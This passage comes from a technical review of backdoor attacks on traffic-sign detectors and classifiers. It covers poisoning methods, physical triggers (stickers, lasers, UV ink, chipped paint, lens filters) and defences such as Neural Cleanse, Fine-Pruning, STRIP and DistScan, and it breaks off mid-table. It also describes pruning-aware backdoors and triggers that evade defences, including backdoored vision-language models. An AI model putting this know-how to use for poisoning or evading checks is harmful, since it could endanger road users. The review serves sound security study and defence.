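| DINO, PTSD | 85.2% / 76.8% | 27.1% / 4.6% | 70.3% / 71.7% | 54.9% / 53.8% |
| YOLOv5, Mapillary | 93.0% / 87.1% | 65.3% / 22.6% | 65.1% / 17.3% | 54.4% / 49.5% |
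| YOLOv5, PTSD | 65.6% / 68.8% | 38.1% / 20.9% | 35.5% / 20.1% | 50.7% / 46.0% |

On Faster R-CNN, the attacks that only shrink or delete boxes had almost no effect. On YOLOv5 with the Mapillary dataset, they hid about 65% of the signs when the trigger was in a fixed place, but only about 20% when its position varied. Some attackers don't need the trigger to work in random positions, since a person with a sticker can choose where on the sign to put it.

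The attacks don't seem to depend on the blue square, which Dunnett and colleagues chose to match PTSD. They also tried green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares with BadDet+ on FCOS and DINO, and every one worked at least as well as blue. With random positions on FCOS, for example, blue hid 83.7% of the signs and the other four hid between 93.0% and 96.3%. These included red and yellow, which might have done worse because they blend into many signs.

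### Retraining and compression

Dunnett and colleagues tried to weaken the backdoors by retraining the Mapillary detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the training set. They repeated each test ten times with different images, using ordinary retraining and a *sharpness-aware* version, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even if they change slightly. BadDet+ still hid more than 40% of triggered signs in most cases. For misclassification, plain BadDet generally survived retraining better than BadDet+, except on FCOS.

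They also compressed the test images as JPEGs, which discards fine detail and could damage a small trigger. On FCOS and DINO, no level of compression stopped the attacks without seriously harming ordinary detection. The best compromise, a JPEG quality of 25, still left the misclassification ASR above 60% and the TDR below 45%.

### Is poisoned data enough?

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is an unreliable way to plant a strong backdoor in a detector. In an appendix, they make the stronger claim that disappearance attacks work only if the attacker controls training.

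They base the broader claim partly on tests with higher poisoning rates. As the rate rose, the box-shrinking and box-deleting attacks hid more signs, but clean mAP fell, and neither attack matched BadDet+ at any rate. Higher rates hardly changed MORPHING's results. Even at a 100% rate, Faster R-CNN and FCOS models poisoned with BadDet still gave some signs both labels.

Hiding objects from a detector is harder than changing their labels, plausibly because nearly all the boxes a detector considers are background. The few boxes that cover a triggered sign therefore add little to the total loss when the attacker marks them as background too.

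However, the BadDet reruns could have included more poisoned objects even at a poisoning rate of 100%, because each poisoned image contained only one triggered object. Chan and colleagues had put a trigger on every object they wanted to relabel. COCO images contain about seven objects on average, so the original attack would have given the detector many more poisoned examples at the same nominal rate. This difference might explain some of the leftover labels, and the published tests can't rule it out.

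The claim in the appendix doesn't fit the DINO results. Deleting boxes, which requires no control of training, hid 94% of Mapillary signs with fixed triggers and 87% with random ones. It also left DINO with a clean mAP of about 56%, compared with 53% to 54% for BadDet+ and 59.3% without a backdoor. BadDet on YOLOv5 is an equally good counterexample for misclassification.

The choice of comparisons may also have favoured BadDet+. Dunnett and colleagues chose its poisoning rate and adjusted its penalty strength for YOLOv5, but in the main tests they ran the older attacks at the rates their designers had published. They also converted MORPHING's disappearance attack to hide any class of sign. But they did try other rates for the older attacks, and they published the YOLOv5 results in which their own method lost. They repeated the claim in their May 2026 paper on repairing detectors, but they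 cited these same experiments, so the later paper isn't independent confirmation.

Other groups also report successful attacks on detectors using altered training images. *FIGhost*, for instance, describes its fluorescent-ink backdoor as effective on physical signs. But if its success rates count only whether the attacker's label appears, they could include double labels, as BadDet's do.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the appendix. An outsider who can only poison images can't rely on one method to work against every detector, and hiding signs from Faster R-CNN looks especially hard. An attacker who knows that the victim uses DINO or YOLOv5 is more likely to succeed. Dunnett and colleagues did not retest attacks that make a detector report nonexistent signs, and they accept that existing data-poisoning methods already do this well.

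## Do the triggers work on real signs?

A camera's lens, sensor and software all change how a trigger on a real sign looks before it reaches the network, whereas a trigger pasted into a test image arrives exactly as the attacker drew it. Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign with a Post-it note on it and showed that a backdoor trained on pasted triggers can respond to a real one, but a single photograph isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

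### What the camera does to a trigger

Distance has the most predictable effect. When a camera faces a flat object, the object's width in the image is

width in pixels = f × W / Z

where W is the object's real width, Z is its distance and f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. Suppose f is 1,200, which gives a field of view of about 56 degrees in a frame 1,280 pixels wide. The table shows a sign 60 centimetres wide with a trigger one-sixth as wide, or 10 centimetres.

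| Distance | Width of the sign | Width of the trigger | Pixels in a square trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 144 pixels | 24 pixels | 576 |
| 20 m | 36 pixels | 6 pixels | 36 |
| 40 m | 18 pixels | 3 pixels | 9 |

Doubling the focal length, f, doubles every width. Chiu and colleagues' camera probably had an f about twice as high, since their signs were 25 pixels wide at 50 to 60 metres.

Zimmer and colleagues' classifier could recognise signs of 18×18 pixels. A similar classifier might therefore identify the sign in the table correctly at 40 metres, where the trigger is only three pixels wide.

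Viewing angle matters less for a flat sticker. Turning a sign by θ multiplies its apparent width by cos θ, so a 25-degree turn removes only 9% of the width, while a 60-degree turn removes half.

Motion blur gets worse as the car approaches. If a car drives at speed v past a sign that stands X metres to the side of the camera's path, then during an exposure of t seconds the sign moves across the image by about

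blur in pixels = f × X × v × t / Z²

At 50 km/h, with the sign 3 metres to the side and an exposure of one-hundredth of a second, the blur is a little over one pixel at 20 metres and five pixels at 10 metres. The trigger is 6 and 12 pixels wide at those distances, so the blur grows from about a fifth of the trigger's width to two-fifths. Cameras use much shorter exposures in bright daylight, so blur is mainly a problem at dusk and at night.

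Strong light can wash out a trigger's colour, and dim light adds random noise to the image. Compression loses some fine detail, so it would destroy a picture hidden in the lowest bits of each pixel, but a solid coloured patch a few centimetres wide should survive.

Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, measured several of these effects separately. They assumed an attacker who controls training, and trained the one-stage detector YOLOv5 on COCO to miss people who had the trigger, a picture of a face, on them. With 10% of the labelled objects poisoned, a trigger scaled to each person hid 85.9% of them, while their version of Chan and colleagues' BadDet attack, with a trigger of constant size, hid 20.4%. Chan and colleagues had reported 57.4% for a similar attack on YOLOv3, so the size of this gap probably depends on how Qian and colleagues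 set up the older attack.

The researchers then degraded the test images with software. The table shows the share of people the detector missed under the mildest and harshest versions of each effect. In the hardened attack, the attacker computes the noise that best hides the trigger and trains the backdoor to respond despite that noise.

| Effect | Ordinary backdoor | Hardened backdoor |
|---|---|---|
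| Random noise | 83.8% to 48.1% | 85.5% to 66.8% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% to 10.4% | 82.7% to 15.4% |
| Rain | 74.1% to 69.4% | 78.7% to 76.3% |
| Colour saturation cut to 80% and to 20% | 55.4% to 25.4% | 67.8% to 45.1% |

Strong blur stopped both versions from working, while rain made little difference, probably because the drops left most of the trigger visible. Even small changes in colour saturation, used to simulate changes in light, were damaging. Raising saturation by 20% cut the ordinary backdoor's success rate to 16.0%, although it also made an unpoisoned detector less accurate. Signs usually fill less of a frame than people do, so the same effects could do more harm to a trigger on a sign.

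### Videos from driving cars

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to ordinary driving in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They put physical triggers on traffic signs and vehicles, filmed them from moving cars and drones, and ran several kinds of detector on the videos, which they also released as a public test set.

Their main finding is that pasting a digital trigger into training images, the usual way of poisoning data, produces effective real-world attacks on classifiers but not on detectors. The geometry described above may be one reason. A classifier receives every sign at the same size, whereas in the whole frame that a detector processes, the trigger shrinks from 24 pixels to 3.

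Doan and colleagues designed MORPHING to close this gap, and they call it "remarkably successful" with physical triggers. Pasting extra objects into the training images may help because the detector trains on the trigger in more places and at more sizes.

In clips on the project's website, Doan and colleagues use a trigger to make a detector report eight kinds of sign as a 110 km/h limit: stop, stop ahead, give way, keep left, left turn, right turn, T-junction and 80 km/h. In another set of clips, the detector misses six kinds of sign, including stop and give way. The clips show that both attacks can work on a road, but the website doesn't give a success rate for either attack or the size of the test set.

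Reruns by Dunnett and colleagues on PTSD's photographs give a rough idea of how well the triggers work on real signs. MORPHING hid about half the signs from some detectors and few from others.

Those reruns also complicate Doan and colleagues' main finding, because backdoors trained on pasted triggers did respond to real ones, although many signs kept their correct label alongside the wrong one. Counting only the cases where the wrong label replaced the correct one would have made the attack look much weaker. The attack is also easier in still photographs than in video from a moving car.

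### Light, paint and filters

A sticker is visible to everyone as soon as the attacker puts it up, so researchers have looked for triggers that an attacker can switch on when a car approaches, or that look like ordinary wear.

*LaserGuider* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) projects a laser spot onto the sign from a distance. *FIGhost* and *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) both use a marking that people can't see until ultraviolet light makes it glow. *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks, SPBA I and II. One uses paint chipped from the edge of a sign, and the other uses a coloured filter over the car's own camera.

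| Attack | Models tested | Physical test | Distance | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaserGuider | Classifiers | 676 street photographs, cropped to the sign | 5–30 m | 90.5–95.3% |
| FRBAT | Classifiers | One sign panel on a tripod, by day and night | 1–4 m | 90–100% by day up to 2 m, 50–100% at night |
| SPBA I, chipped paint | Classifiers | 1,000 images of 10 real signs | Not reported | 91.5–93.5% |
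| SPBA II, camera filter | Classifiers | Three filters | Not reported | 90.5–96.2% |
| FIGhost | Detectors and vision-language models | 104 photographs | 5 m | 94.2–100% |

Most of these rates are above 90%, but they come from very different tests. Only FIGhost's rates come from models that could, in principle, locate the sign themselves.

### Laser spots on street signs

LaserGuider's tests cover the widest range of distances and the most varied signs. Xu and colleagues cropped 16,130 training images of signs from TT100K, the Chinese street dataset, pasted computer-drawn laser spots onto 5% of them, and changed the labels of those images to "stop and yield". The attacker in this scenario only publishes a dataset and does not control training.

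For the test, one person aimed lasers of three colours at real signs from more than 30 metres away while another photographed the signs from 5 to 30 metres away. An unpoisoned network never labelled these photographs "stop and yield", so the laser spots don't cause that error by themselves. The backdoored networks were about 96% accurate on clean images, compared with 96.8% for the unpoisoned one.

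For every colour, the first attempt succeeded less than 40% of the time. Xu and colleagues then adjusted the size, brightness and position of the drawn spots until the success rates passed 90%. They tested each adjustment on the same photographs they used to measure the final rates, so a trigger tuned this way would probably do somewhat worse on other signs.

It is hard to say how much worse. Xu and colleagues tried the adjusted spots on three other network designs, with success rates of 70.7% to 99.5%. The adjustments were therefore not specific to one network, but these tests also used the same photographs.

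On a vision transformer, varying the spot's position in the training images raised the success rate from 31% to 62% for the red laser and from 52% to 88% for the green one. A network trained only on images with the spot in the centre of the sign may not recognise it elsewhere, and someone aiming a laser from 30 metres can't place it precisely.

Xu and colleagues also replaced some of the drawn spots in the training data with photographs of real ones, which lowered the success rate. They suggest the drop occurred because the drawn spots covered a wider range of appearances. The result supports Doan and colleagues' observation that digital poisoning is enough against classifiers.

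Some attacks failed because the spot was too bright or too dim, and others because the spot made the sign look like a different one. For example, an overexposed blue spot looked like the slanted arrow on a "motor vehicle lane" sign, and the network predicted that label instead of the attacker's.

The attacker can also train one network to misread signs differently depending on the laser's colour. Xu and colleagues trained a network to read signs with a red spot as "stop and yield" and signs with a green spot as a speed limit. The red attack succeeded 80.3% of the time and the green attack 84.9%, although each colour appeared in only 2.5% of the training images.

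Xu and colleagues cropped every photograph so that the sign was complete, centred and large. Their results therefore leave out the difficulty of doing this with a detector in a car. The researchers also report one success rate per colour for all distances combined, so a high rate at 5 metres could hide a much lower one at 30.

### A glow that fades in daylight

FRBAT also needs only poisoned data. With pasted triggers and 5% of the training images poisoned, it reached an average ASR of 97.1% on GTSRB across four classifiers. With 1% poisoned, it still reached 91.1% on GTSRB with one of those classifiers, but only 8.8% on BelgiumTS. BelgiumTS is a smaller Belgian dataset, so the same rate poisons fewer images, and the number of poisoned images may matter more than their share.

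Shrinking the pasted trigger pattern from 5% to 1% of the image cut the attack success rate on GTSRB from 94.5% to 53.1%.

In the physical test, Wu and colleagues placed a sign on a tripod and photographed it from 1 to 4 metres away and from up to 25 degrees to either side. By day, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time at 1 and 2 metres. They recorded no daytime results at 3 metres and beyond, where the pattern was no longer clearly visible. At night, the attack worked at every distance, but its success rate fell to 50% at one angle at 4 metres. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten trials for each combination of distance and angle.

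In a one-minute video, the classifier identified the sign correctly before anyone marked it and while the marking was invisible. When the lamp was on, it misidentified the sign, with 99% confidence at one moment and 79% at another. It identified the sign correctly again when the lamp was off.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds, so if it first encounters the trigger at that distance, it has almost no time to react to the wrong label. The published test therefore shows that the trigger can change the label, but not that it would affect a moving car.

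### Chipped paint and a filter on the lens

A trigger that looks like chipped paint needs no lamp or laser at the roadside. Jiang and colleagues wrote software that finds the sign in each training image and adds white pixels along its edge. They then imitated this damage on ten real signs and took 1,000 photographs of them. The effective sample is smaller than 1,000 because the images average 100 per sign, so a failure on one sign could lower the success rate by up to ten points.

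If a trigger imitates wear, natural wear on a sign can also activate the backdoor. In digital tests without any countermeasure, randomly chipped paint activated it in 80.5% of cases on TSRD and 87.7% on GTSRB. A developer would soon notice that the recogniser misread most old signs.

To prevent accidental activation, Jiang and colleagues added decoy images with random chips and correct labels to the training data. The decoys nearly eliminated it, lowered attack success by at most 1.5 points, and slightly raised clean accuracy. However, they made up another 5% of the data, so the attacker had to supply about twice as many altered images. The physical results don't include ordinary weathered signs, which would be the natural way to check whether the decoys worked.

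In the second attack, the filter shifts the colours of everything the camera records, and the backdoored network misreads one chosen kind of sign. All three filters worked more than 90% of the time. The trigger doesn't depend on the sign's distance or angle, because the filter stays in front of the lens. But someone who can reach the camera can also cover or smear the lens, so the backdoor mainly helps the attacker by causing a chosen error instead of a general failure. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned network makes the same error through the filter.

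*Phantom* (2026) uses physical interactions between objects as its trigger, somewhat like Zhao and colleagues' person under an umbrella. The attack exploits the step in which a detector removes duplicate boxes, and the paper reports that it also works in physical environments. This is evidence about detectors in general and does not show how well such a trigger would work with signs.

### FIGhost's 104 photographs

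FIGhost tests more kinds of model than the other attacks in the table. It attacks Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLOv11 and two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about images. Its attacker has full control of training and uploads the finished model for others to download.

The trigger is a small red heart that resembles graffiti and appears only under ultraviolet light. To keep it inside signs of every shape, the paper limits its width to

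s = h × w / (4h + 2w)

where w and h are the sign's width and height. For a sign that is as wide as it is high, s is w/6. The heart therefore has the same width as the trigger in the pixel example, 10 centimetres on a 60-centimetre sign.

The attack tries to make the model miss a real sign, report a stop sign where there is only a blank panel, or mistake another sign for a stop sign. The main test used signs 60 centimetres wide, with both the camera and the lamp 5 metres away. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) first for models trained on GTSRB, then for models trained on TSRD.

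| Goal | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11 | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sign | 99.0% / 96.2% | 98.1% / 97.1% | 100% / 95.2% | 97.1% / 94.2% |
| False stop sign on a blank panel | 97.1% / 99.0% | 96.2% / 97.1% | 95.2% / 96.2% | 94.2% / 98.1% |
| Wrong sign | 100% / 100% | 96.2% / 97.1% | 100% / 100% | 96.2% / 99.0% |

The lowest rate, 94.23%, corresponds to 98 successes in 104 photographs. Each photograph changes the rate by almost one percentage point, so most of the differences in the table amount to a handful of images. If the photographs were independent, 98 successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 88% to 97%. The uncertainty is greater than that because all the photographs were taken from the same distance and in the same light.

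There was probably more than one set of photographs, because the attack on blank panels must have needed photographs of blank panels. But the paper mentions only one set, of 104, and every rate is consistent with that total.

FIGhost does not report how often the unpoisoned models fail on the glowing signs, a control that Gu et al. and Xu et al. both included. This omission matters most for the vision-language models, which make strange errors even without a backdoor. In the paper's own examples, the unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5 recommends a complete stop for a 30 km/h sign and a left turn for a blank sign.

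The backdoored version of LLaVA-1.5 also produces answers that reveal the backdoor. One answer describes a round white sign with a heart on it and still calls it a stop sign. An engineer who read such answers would notice the heart, but it would stay hidden if the car used only the recommended action.

### Distance, light and weather

FIGhost's success rate falls sharply when the car is more than 20 metres from the sign. At that distance, the heart would be six pixels wide with the camera in the pixel example. The paper used a phone camera, which probably recorded the sign in more detail, so the attack might fail at a shorter distance with a car's camera. The attack may also fail when the lamp is more than 20 metres from the sign. The laser in LaserGuider worked from more than 30 metres.

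The paper argues that the decline with distance doesn't matter much, because a car decides only after it comes close and recognises the sign. This argument depends on whether the car has already recognised the sign correctly from further away.

Brighter surroundings make the glow harder to see. At up to 1,000 lux, typical of a well-lit office or a very dull day, the wrong-sign attack succeeded every time on Faster R-CNN. At 3,000 lux, it succeeded 88.5% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 83.7% on MiniGPT-4.

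The weather results are hard to reconcile with these figures. FIGhost reports success rates of 91% to 96% in sunny weather, although direct sunlight usually measures tens of thousands of lux. The test may have taken place in the shade or late in the day, but the paper doesn't give the light level. FRBAT, which used a similar lamp, found the pattern too faint in daytime from 3 metres. The two papers used different patterns and markings, which may explain some of the disagreement. Until someone repeats the test in measured sunlight, the evidence that these attacks work will be much stronger for night and heavy cloud than for sunny weather.

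Rain and fog had a moderate effect. The rates ranged from 87.5% for LLaVA-1.5 to 92.3% for MiniGPT-4 in fog, and from 89.4% to 93.3% in rain. They were lower because both the sign and the trigger were harder to see.

### The JPEG and STRIP tests

FIGhost includes two tests of possible defences. The first compressed all images as JPEGs, including those used for training. The ASR stayed at 96% or higher for every model, which makes sense because the heart is a solid patch of colour with little fine detail to lose. When the training images are compressed, the model can also learn what the compressed trigger looks like. A test that compressed only the images from the road would have been harder for the attacker.

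The second test used STRIP, which blends an input image with several others and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Blending should make an ordinary sign hard to recognise, while a strong trigger should still produce the target class. STRIP lowered the average ASR by only 2.9 percentage points. The largest drop was on YOLOv11, where the rate fell from 96.2% to 92.3%, a difference of four photographs.

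FIGhost suggests that blending covers the heart or changes the result, so the model doesn't keep predicting the target class. But the paper reports only the ASR that remained after STRIP, not the share of ordinary images that STRIP wrongly flagged. A defender can always catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms, so the remaining ASR depends on a threshold that the paper doesn't state. STRIP was also designed for classifiers, and the paper doesn't explain how it measured changes in a detector's output.

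### What a detector can learn from crops

The detectors in FIGhost were trained on the close-up images in GTSRB and TSRD, and without a backdoor they scored above 99% mAP. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests on Mapillary's street photographs, Faster R-CNN scored only about 55%. Differences in scoring may explain part of that gap, but finding a sign that almost fills the picture is also much easier.

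A short calculation shows how easy. With GTSRB's border of about 10%, a sign 100 pixels wide and high comes in an image of about 120 by 120. Suppose a detector ignores the picture and always draws its box around the whole image. The IoU is then

100² / 120² ≈ 0.69

which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. The detector gets full marks for position without finding anything, and its score depends entirely on the class it assigns.

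A test on such crops can show that a detector's classification part has learned the trigger and that the trigger suppresses the box around a large, central sign. Like the classifier tests on crops, it can't show whether the system would find a sign in a busy street or whether the trigger would affect other signs in the frame.

The 104 physical photographs are a better test than the crops because a real camera recorded the trigger. But the sign is large at 5 metres, and the paper doesn't describe how much of each photograph the sign fills. The high rates for Faster R-CNN therefore provide little evidence of how well the attack would work at a useful distance.

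### Cars that remember signs

A car does not have to recognise a sign in every frame. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented as the first large-scale test of physical evasion attacks on commercial systems, found that these systems commonly store a detected sign until the car no longer needs it, for example when the car passes the sign's position. The paper's term for this is *spatial memorisation*.

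The same memory would work against a backdoor that hides signs. To keep a sign off the display, the attack has to succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory. If the attack hides the sign with probability p at each of n such moments, and the moments are independent, then

P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

If the attack hides the sign in each frame with probability p = 0.98, the sign stays hidden for all n = 40 frames in only 45% of passes, and with p = 0.90, in 1.5%. Real frames are not independent. An attack that works in one frame is likely to work in the next, so the true chance would be higher than the formula gives. The attacker would also benefit if the system had to detect a sign several times before remembering it.

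Because the system remembers signs, a backdoor that works only at close range can also activate too late. Suppose the car can recognise the sign from 40 metres, but the trigger works only within 20. At 50 km/h, the car takes 1.4 seconds to drive from 40 to 20 metres, and a camera recording 30 frames a second takes 43 frames in that time. The system would probably store the correct sign before the trigger could work.

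Memory could help an attacker who wants the car to display a sign that isn't there, as in FIGhost's attack, which produces a false stop sign on a blank panel. If one false detection were enough to enter the memory, an attack that succeeded in 5% of frames would succeed at least once in 40 independent frames with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If the attack instead puts a wrong label on a real sign, the outcome depends on what the system does when a later detection contradicts an earlier one.

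None of the FIGhost, FRBAT, LaserGuider and SPBA papers tested a backdoor in a production vehicle. FIGhost states that it evaluated the model, not the vehicle. Evasion researchers can buy or rent a car and hold an altered sign in front of it. To test a backdoor in the same car, they would first have to get poisoned data or a modified model into the manufacturer's software, or persuade the manufacturer to help.

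## How well do defences find or remove these backdoors?

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, or in each camera image. A company that trains its own network can do all three, because it has the training data and the weights. A company that buys a finished network usually has only the weights, and one that sends its images to an online service has neither. Researchers designed most well-known methods for classifiers, and many need major changes before they work on a detector.

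### Clustering the training images

A defender who has the training images can train the network on them and compare the features it computes for each image. In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024) describe one of the earliest such methods, *Activation Clustering*. It splits the images in each class into two groups, putting images with similar features together. A clean class tends to split into groups of about equal size. If one group is much smaller, the method treats its images as poisoned.

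Defences that use clustering can miss a backdoor when only a few images are poisoned. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 392 GTSRB images, 1% of the training set, and relabels them "100 km/h". The class has about 1,294 genuine images, so the poisoned ones make up 23% of the enlarged class. If the attacker relabels only 39 images, they make up less than 3%. K-means, the usual clustering algorithm, handles such unequal groups badly. It might split the class by a harmless difference, such as daylight and dusk, and the class would pass as clean.

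The method also fails if the attacker poisons more than half of a class, because the smaller group then contains the clean images. Reif and colleagues poisoned up to 70% of the 100 km/h class in their clean-label attack.

Guo and colleagues designed their own method, CCA-UD, to cope with both cases. It uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms a group wherever points lie close together and doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. For each group, the defender computes

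r = average features of the group − average features of verified clean images of the same class

If the group consists of triggered images, r should mostly represent the trigger. The defender adds r to the features of clean images from other classes. If this changes the predicted class of most of those images, the method marks the group as poisoned.

The second step is useful for GTSRB because the dataset's repeated frames of each sign may split even a clean class into many groups. If a group represents one sign in the rain, adding its r to the features of stop signs should not make the model classify them as speed-limit signs.

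Guo and colleagues tested CCA-UD on five classification tasks, including traffic signs, with dirty-label and clean-label attacks. The triggers included small squares and the sinusoidal wave from Barni and colleagues' experiments. Guo and colleagues report that CCA-UD was effective in every scenario and always did better than the earlier methods.

A defender using CCA-UD needs the whole training set, access to the network's internal features and a few verified images of every class. The method therefore suits a company that collects images from the internet and trains its own classifier.

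### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) needs the finished classifier and some clean images, but not the training set. For each class t, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images of other classes to t. With m for a mask that marks which pixels to replace and p for the pattern to put there, the search minimises

Σ_x ℓ(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ‖m‖₁

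The first term is low when the altered images get the label t, and the second is low when the mask is small. A backdoor lets a small pattern produce the label t. Suppose most GTSRB classes need a pattern covering 80 to 150 pixels of a 32×32 image, but "100 km/h" needs only nine. That class probably has a backdoor, and the pattern shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

The comparison between classes works better with GTSRB's 43 classes than with the three groups of US signs in *BadNets*, because it is hard to tell whether one of three numbers is unusually small. The search also assumes that one pattern works on every kind of sign. In the first *BadNets* attack, the sticker changed the classification of stop signs only, so a pattern that also caused warning signs to be classified as speed limits might have to be much larger than the sticker.

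Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many such reverse-engineering tools work against a patch the attacker reuses but work less well when the trigger differs from image to image or the attacker has edited the weights directly.

### Fine-Pruning on the BadNets detector

*Fine-Pruning* describes how a defender can remove the neurons that respond only to the trigger, without knowing the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average output, and removes the least active neurons first. On the sign detector, pruning was applied only to the last shared convolutional layer.

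The defender can't measure the attack's success rate, so they have to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop removing neurons. In the paper's tests on faces, speech and signs, the success rate fell sharply only after the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Removing neurons until clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4% reduced the sign attack's success rate from 98% to 35%.

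An attacker who expects the defender to prune inactive neurons can hide the backdoor in neurons that also recognise ordinary signs. The attacker first removes the inactive neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the inactive neurons back as decoys. Pruning at first removes only the decoys.

The full defence therefore retrains the network on clean images after pruning. The table shows the results on US signs. As before, the attack success rate (ASR) for this random-label attack is one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images to accuracy on clean images.

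| Defence | Ordinary backdoor: clean accuracy | Ordinary backdoor: ASR | Pruning-aware backdoor: clean accuracy | Pruning-aware backdoor: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 99.1% | 82.0% | 89.9% |
| Retraining only | 85.7% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 41.9% |
| Pruning, then retraining | 87.3% | 28.8% | 87.4% | 36.6% |

Retraining alone barely affected the ordinary backdoor, because clean images don't activate the trigger neurons. The network kept the connections from those neurons to the wrong labels, whereas the developer in Gu and colleagues' Swedish experiment had replaced the fully connected layers. Retraining worked better against the pruning-aware backdoor, whose neurons also respond to ordinary signs.

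After pruning and retraining, the network correctly classified about 62% of signs with the sticker, up from less than 1%. Some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because in Gu and colleagues' control, a network without a backdoor scored 8.9% on this measure when signs carried the yellow square. If that also holds here, the backdoor accounts for roughly 20 points of the remaining 28.8%.

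An attacker who knows the defender will use the full defence does better with the pruning-aware version of the attack, which still succeeds 36.6% of the time. The defence also improved clean accuracy, so the buyer has little reason not to try it. It requires the model's weights, a trusted set of labelled images and a few minutes of retraining on the graphics cards used in the paper.

The paper doesn't rule out that a later attacker could find weights that survive the process. All its networks used ReLU, which sets negative neuron outputs to zero. Many newer networks use other activation functions, which makes "inactive" neurons harder to identify.

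### Blending images at run time

STRIP (2019) checks each image while the classifier is in use. The defender blends the image with several others and looks for predictions that hardly change.

STRIP measures this with entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. If a GTSRB classifier divides its probability equally among five signs, H is 1.61. If it gives 98% to one sign and spreads the rest evenly over the other 42, H is about 0.17. An unusually low average over the blends suggests a trigger.

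The defender needs the output probabilities and some clean images, but not the weights. Each check requires many extra runs of the classifier. The method only works if the trigger survives the blend, so it is probably better at detecting a solid sticker than a faint overlay. Blending two pictures equally would halve the strength of Barni and colleagues' wave, for instance. Even a solid trigger may go undetected, since the version tested in the FIGhost paper mostly missed FIGhost's small heart.

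### Why detectors need different defences

A detector reports many objects in each frame, and only one of them may have a trigger, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had to combine the boxes when they adapted STRIP for comparison with their own method in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*. According to the paper's supplementary material, they blended each image with random noise 100 times and averaged the entropy over all the boxes. For Faster R-CNN on VOC, they flagged an image if the average was below 0.3 or above 0.7.

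Averaging entropy across the objects in a frame can hide the attack. If nine ordinary objects have an entropy of 0.60 each and a triggered sign has 0.10, the average is 0.55 and the frame passes. If the trigger makes the sign disappear, the sign has no box and is left out of the average.

Zhang and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen triggered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On synthetic traffic signs with a YOLOv5 detector, the adapted STRIP averaged 0.538 over seven attacks. *Detector Cleanse*, a similar method that Chan and colleagues proposed with BadDet, blends features into each box separately. It averaged 0.651, although it assumes the defender knows what kind of attack to expect.

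Trigger searches also become harder. With 43 sign classes, there are 1,806 ways to turn one class into another, and the defender doesn't know where the trigger has to be relative to the object. An attack that hides signs has no target class to search for. Clustering is also difficult against these attacks, because a sign that the attacker deleted from the annotations has no class label.

Another approach is to clean the image before the model processes it. In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, ZIP, which was developed for classifiers. On COCO, it cut the success rate of a misclassification attack on YOLOv5 from 94.6% to 2.8%, but the detector's mAP was only 30.6%, compared with 52.8% on clean images. Cleaning can leave enough detail to classify one large object but remove the edges a detector needs to place its boxes.

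Fine-Pruning transfers more easily because the defender doesn't need to know the target class or the number of objects. However, its test on signs covered only random mislabelling, so it doesn't show whether pruning would restore detection of signs that a backdoor hides.

### Scanning a finished detector

*ODSCAN* (2024) extends the trigger search to detectors. It narrows the search by assuming that the trigger is local and changes one particular class into another, then looks for a patch that produces this change. The defender needs the model's weights and, according to Zhang and colleagues, training data.

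*Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, Liang and Li, 2024) proposes checking a two-stage detector for backdoors by comparing the output of its region proposal network with that of its later classification module. If a backdoor has corrupted only one of the two, they should disagree more often than in a clean model. The method flags the model when the average disagreement exceeds a set limit. It doesn't work on one-stage detectors such as YOLO.

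Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested both methods against their own, *DistScan*. DistScan uses the boxes that a detector produces before it removes duplicates. The defender runs clean images through the detector and compares each class's share of these boxes with its share in the training data. Wang and colleagues found that a backdoor shifts these shares even when no trigger is present. For example, an attack that relabels objects as "person" tends to make the detector predict more people even in ordinary images.

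With P for the predicted class shares, Q for the training shares and M for the average of the two, the difference is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ_c P_c ln(P_c / M_c) + ½ Σ_c Q_c ln(Q_c / M_c)

If stop, speed-limit and warning signs make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data but 40%, 25% and 35% of the predictions, the score is about 0.014. The score ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 0.69, when they have no class in common. DistScan flags the detector if the score is above a chosen threshold.

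The main tests used 288 models and three attacks: Sponge, which floods a frame with false detections; Blinding, which hides everything; and BadDet's global misclassification. On average, DistScan correctly classified 97% of the models as clean or backdoored. The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN, the only detector in these tests on which all three methods could run. Half the models in each row had no backdoor, so calling every model clean would score 50%.

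| Attack and dataset | DistScan | Module comparison | ODSCAN |
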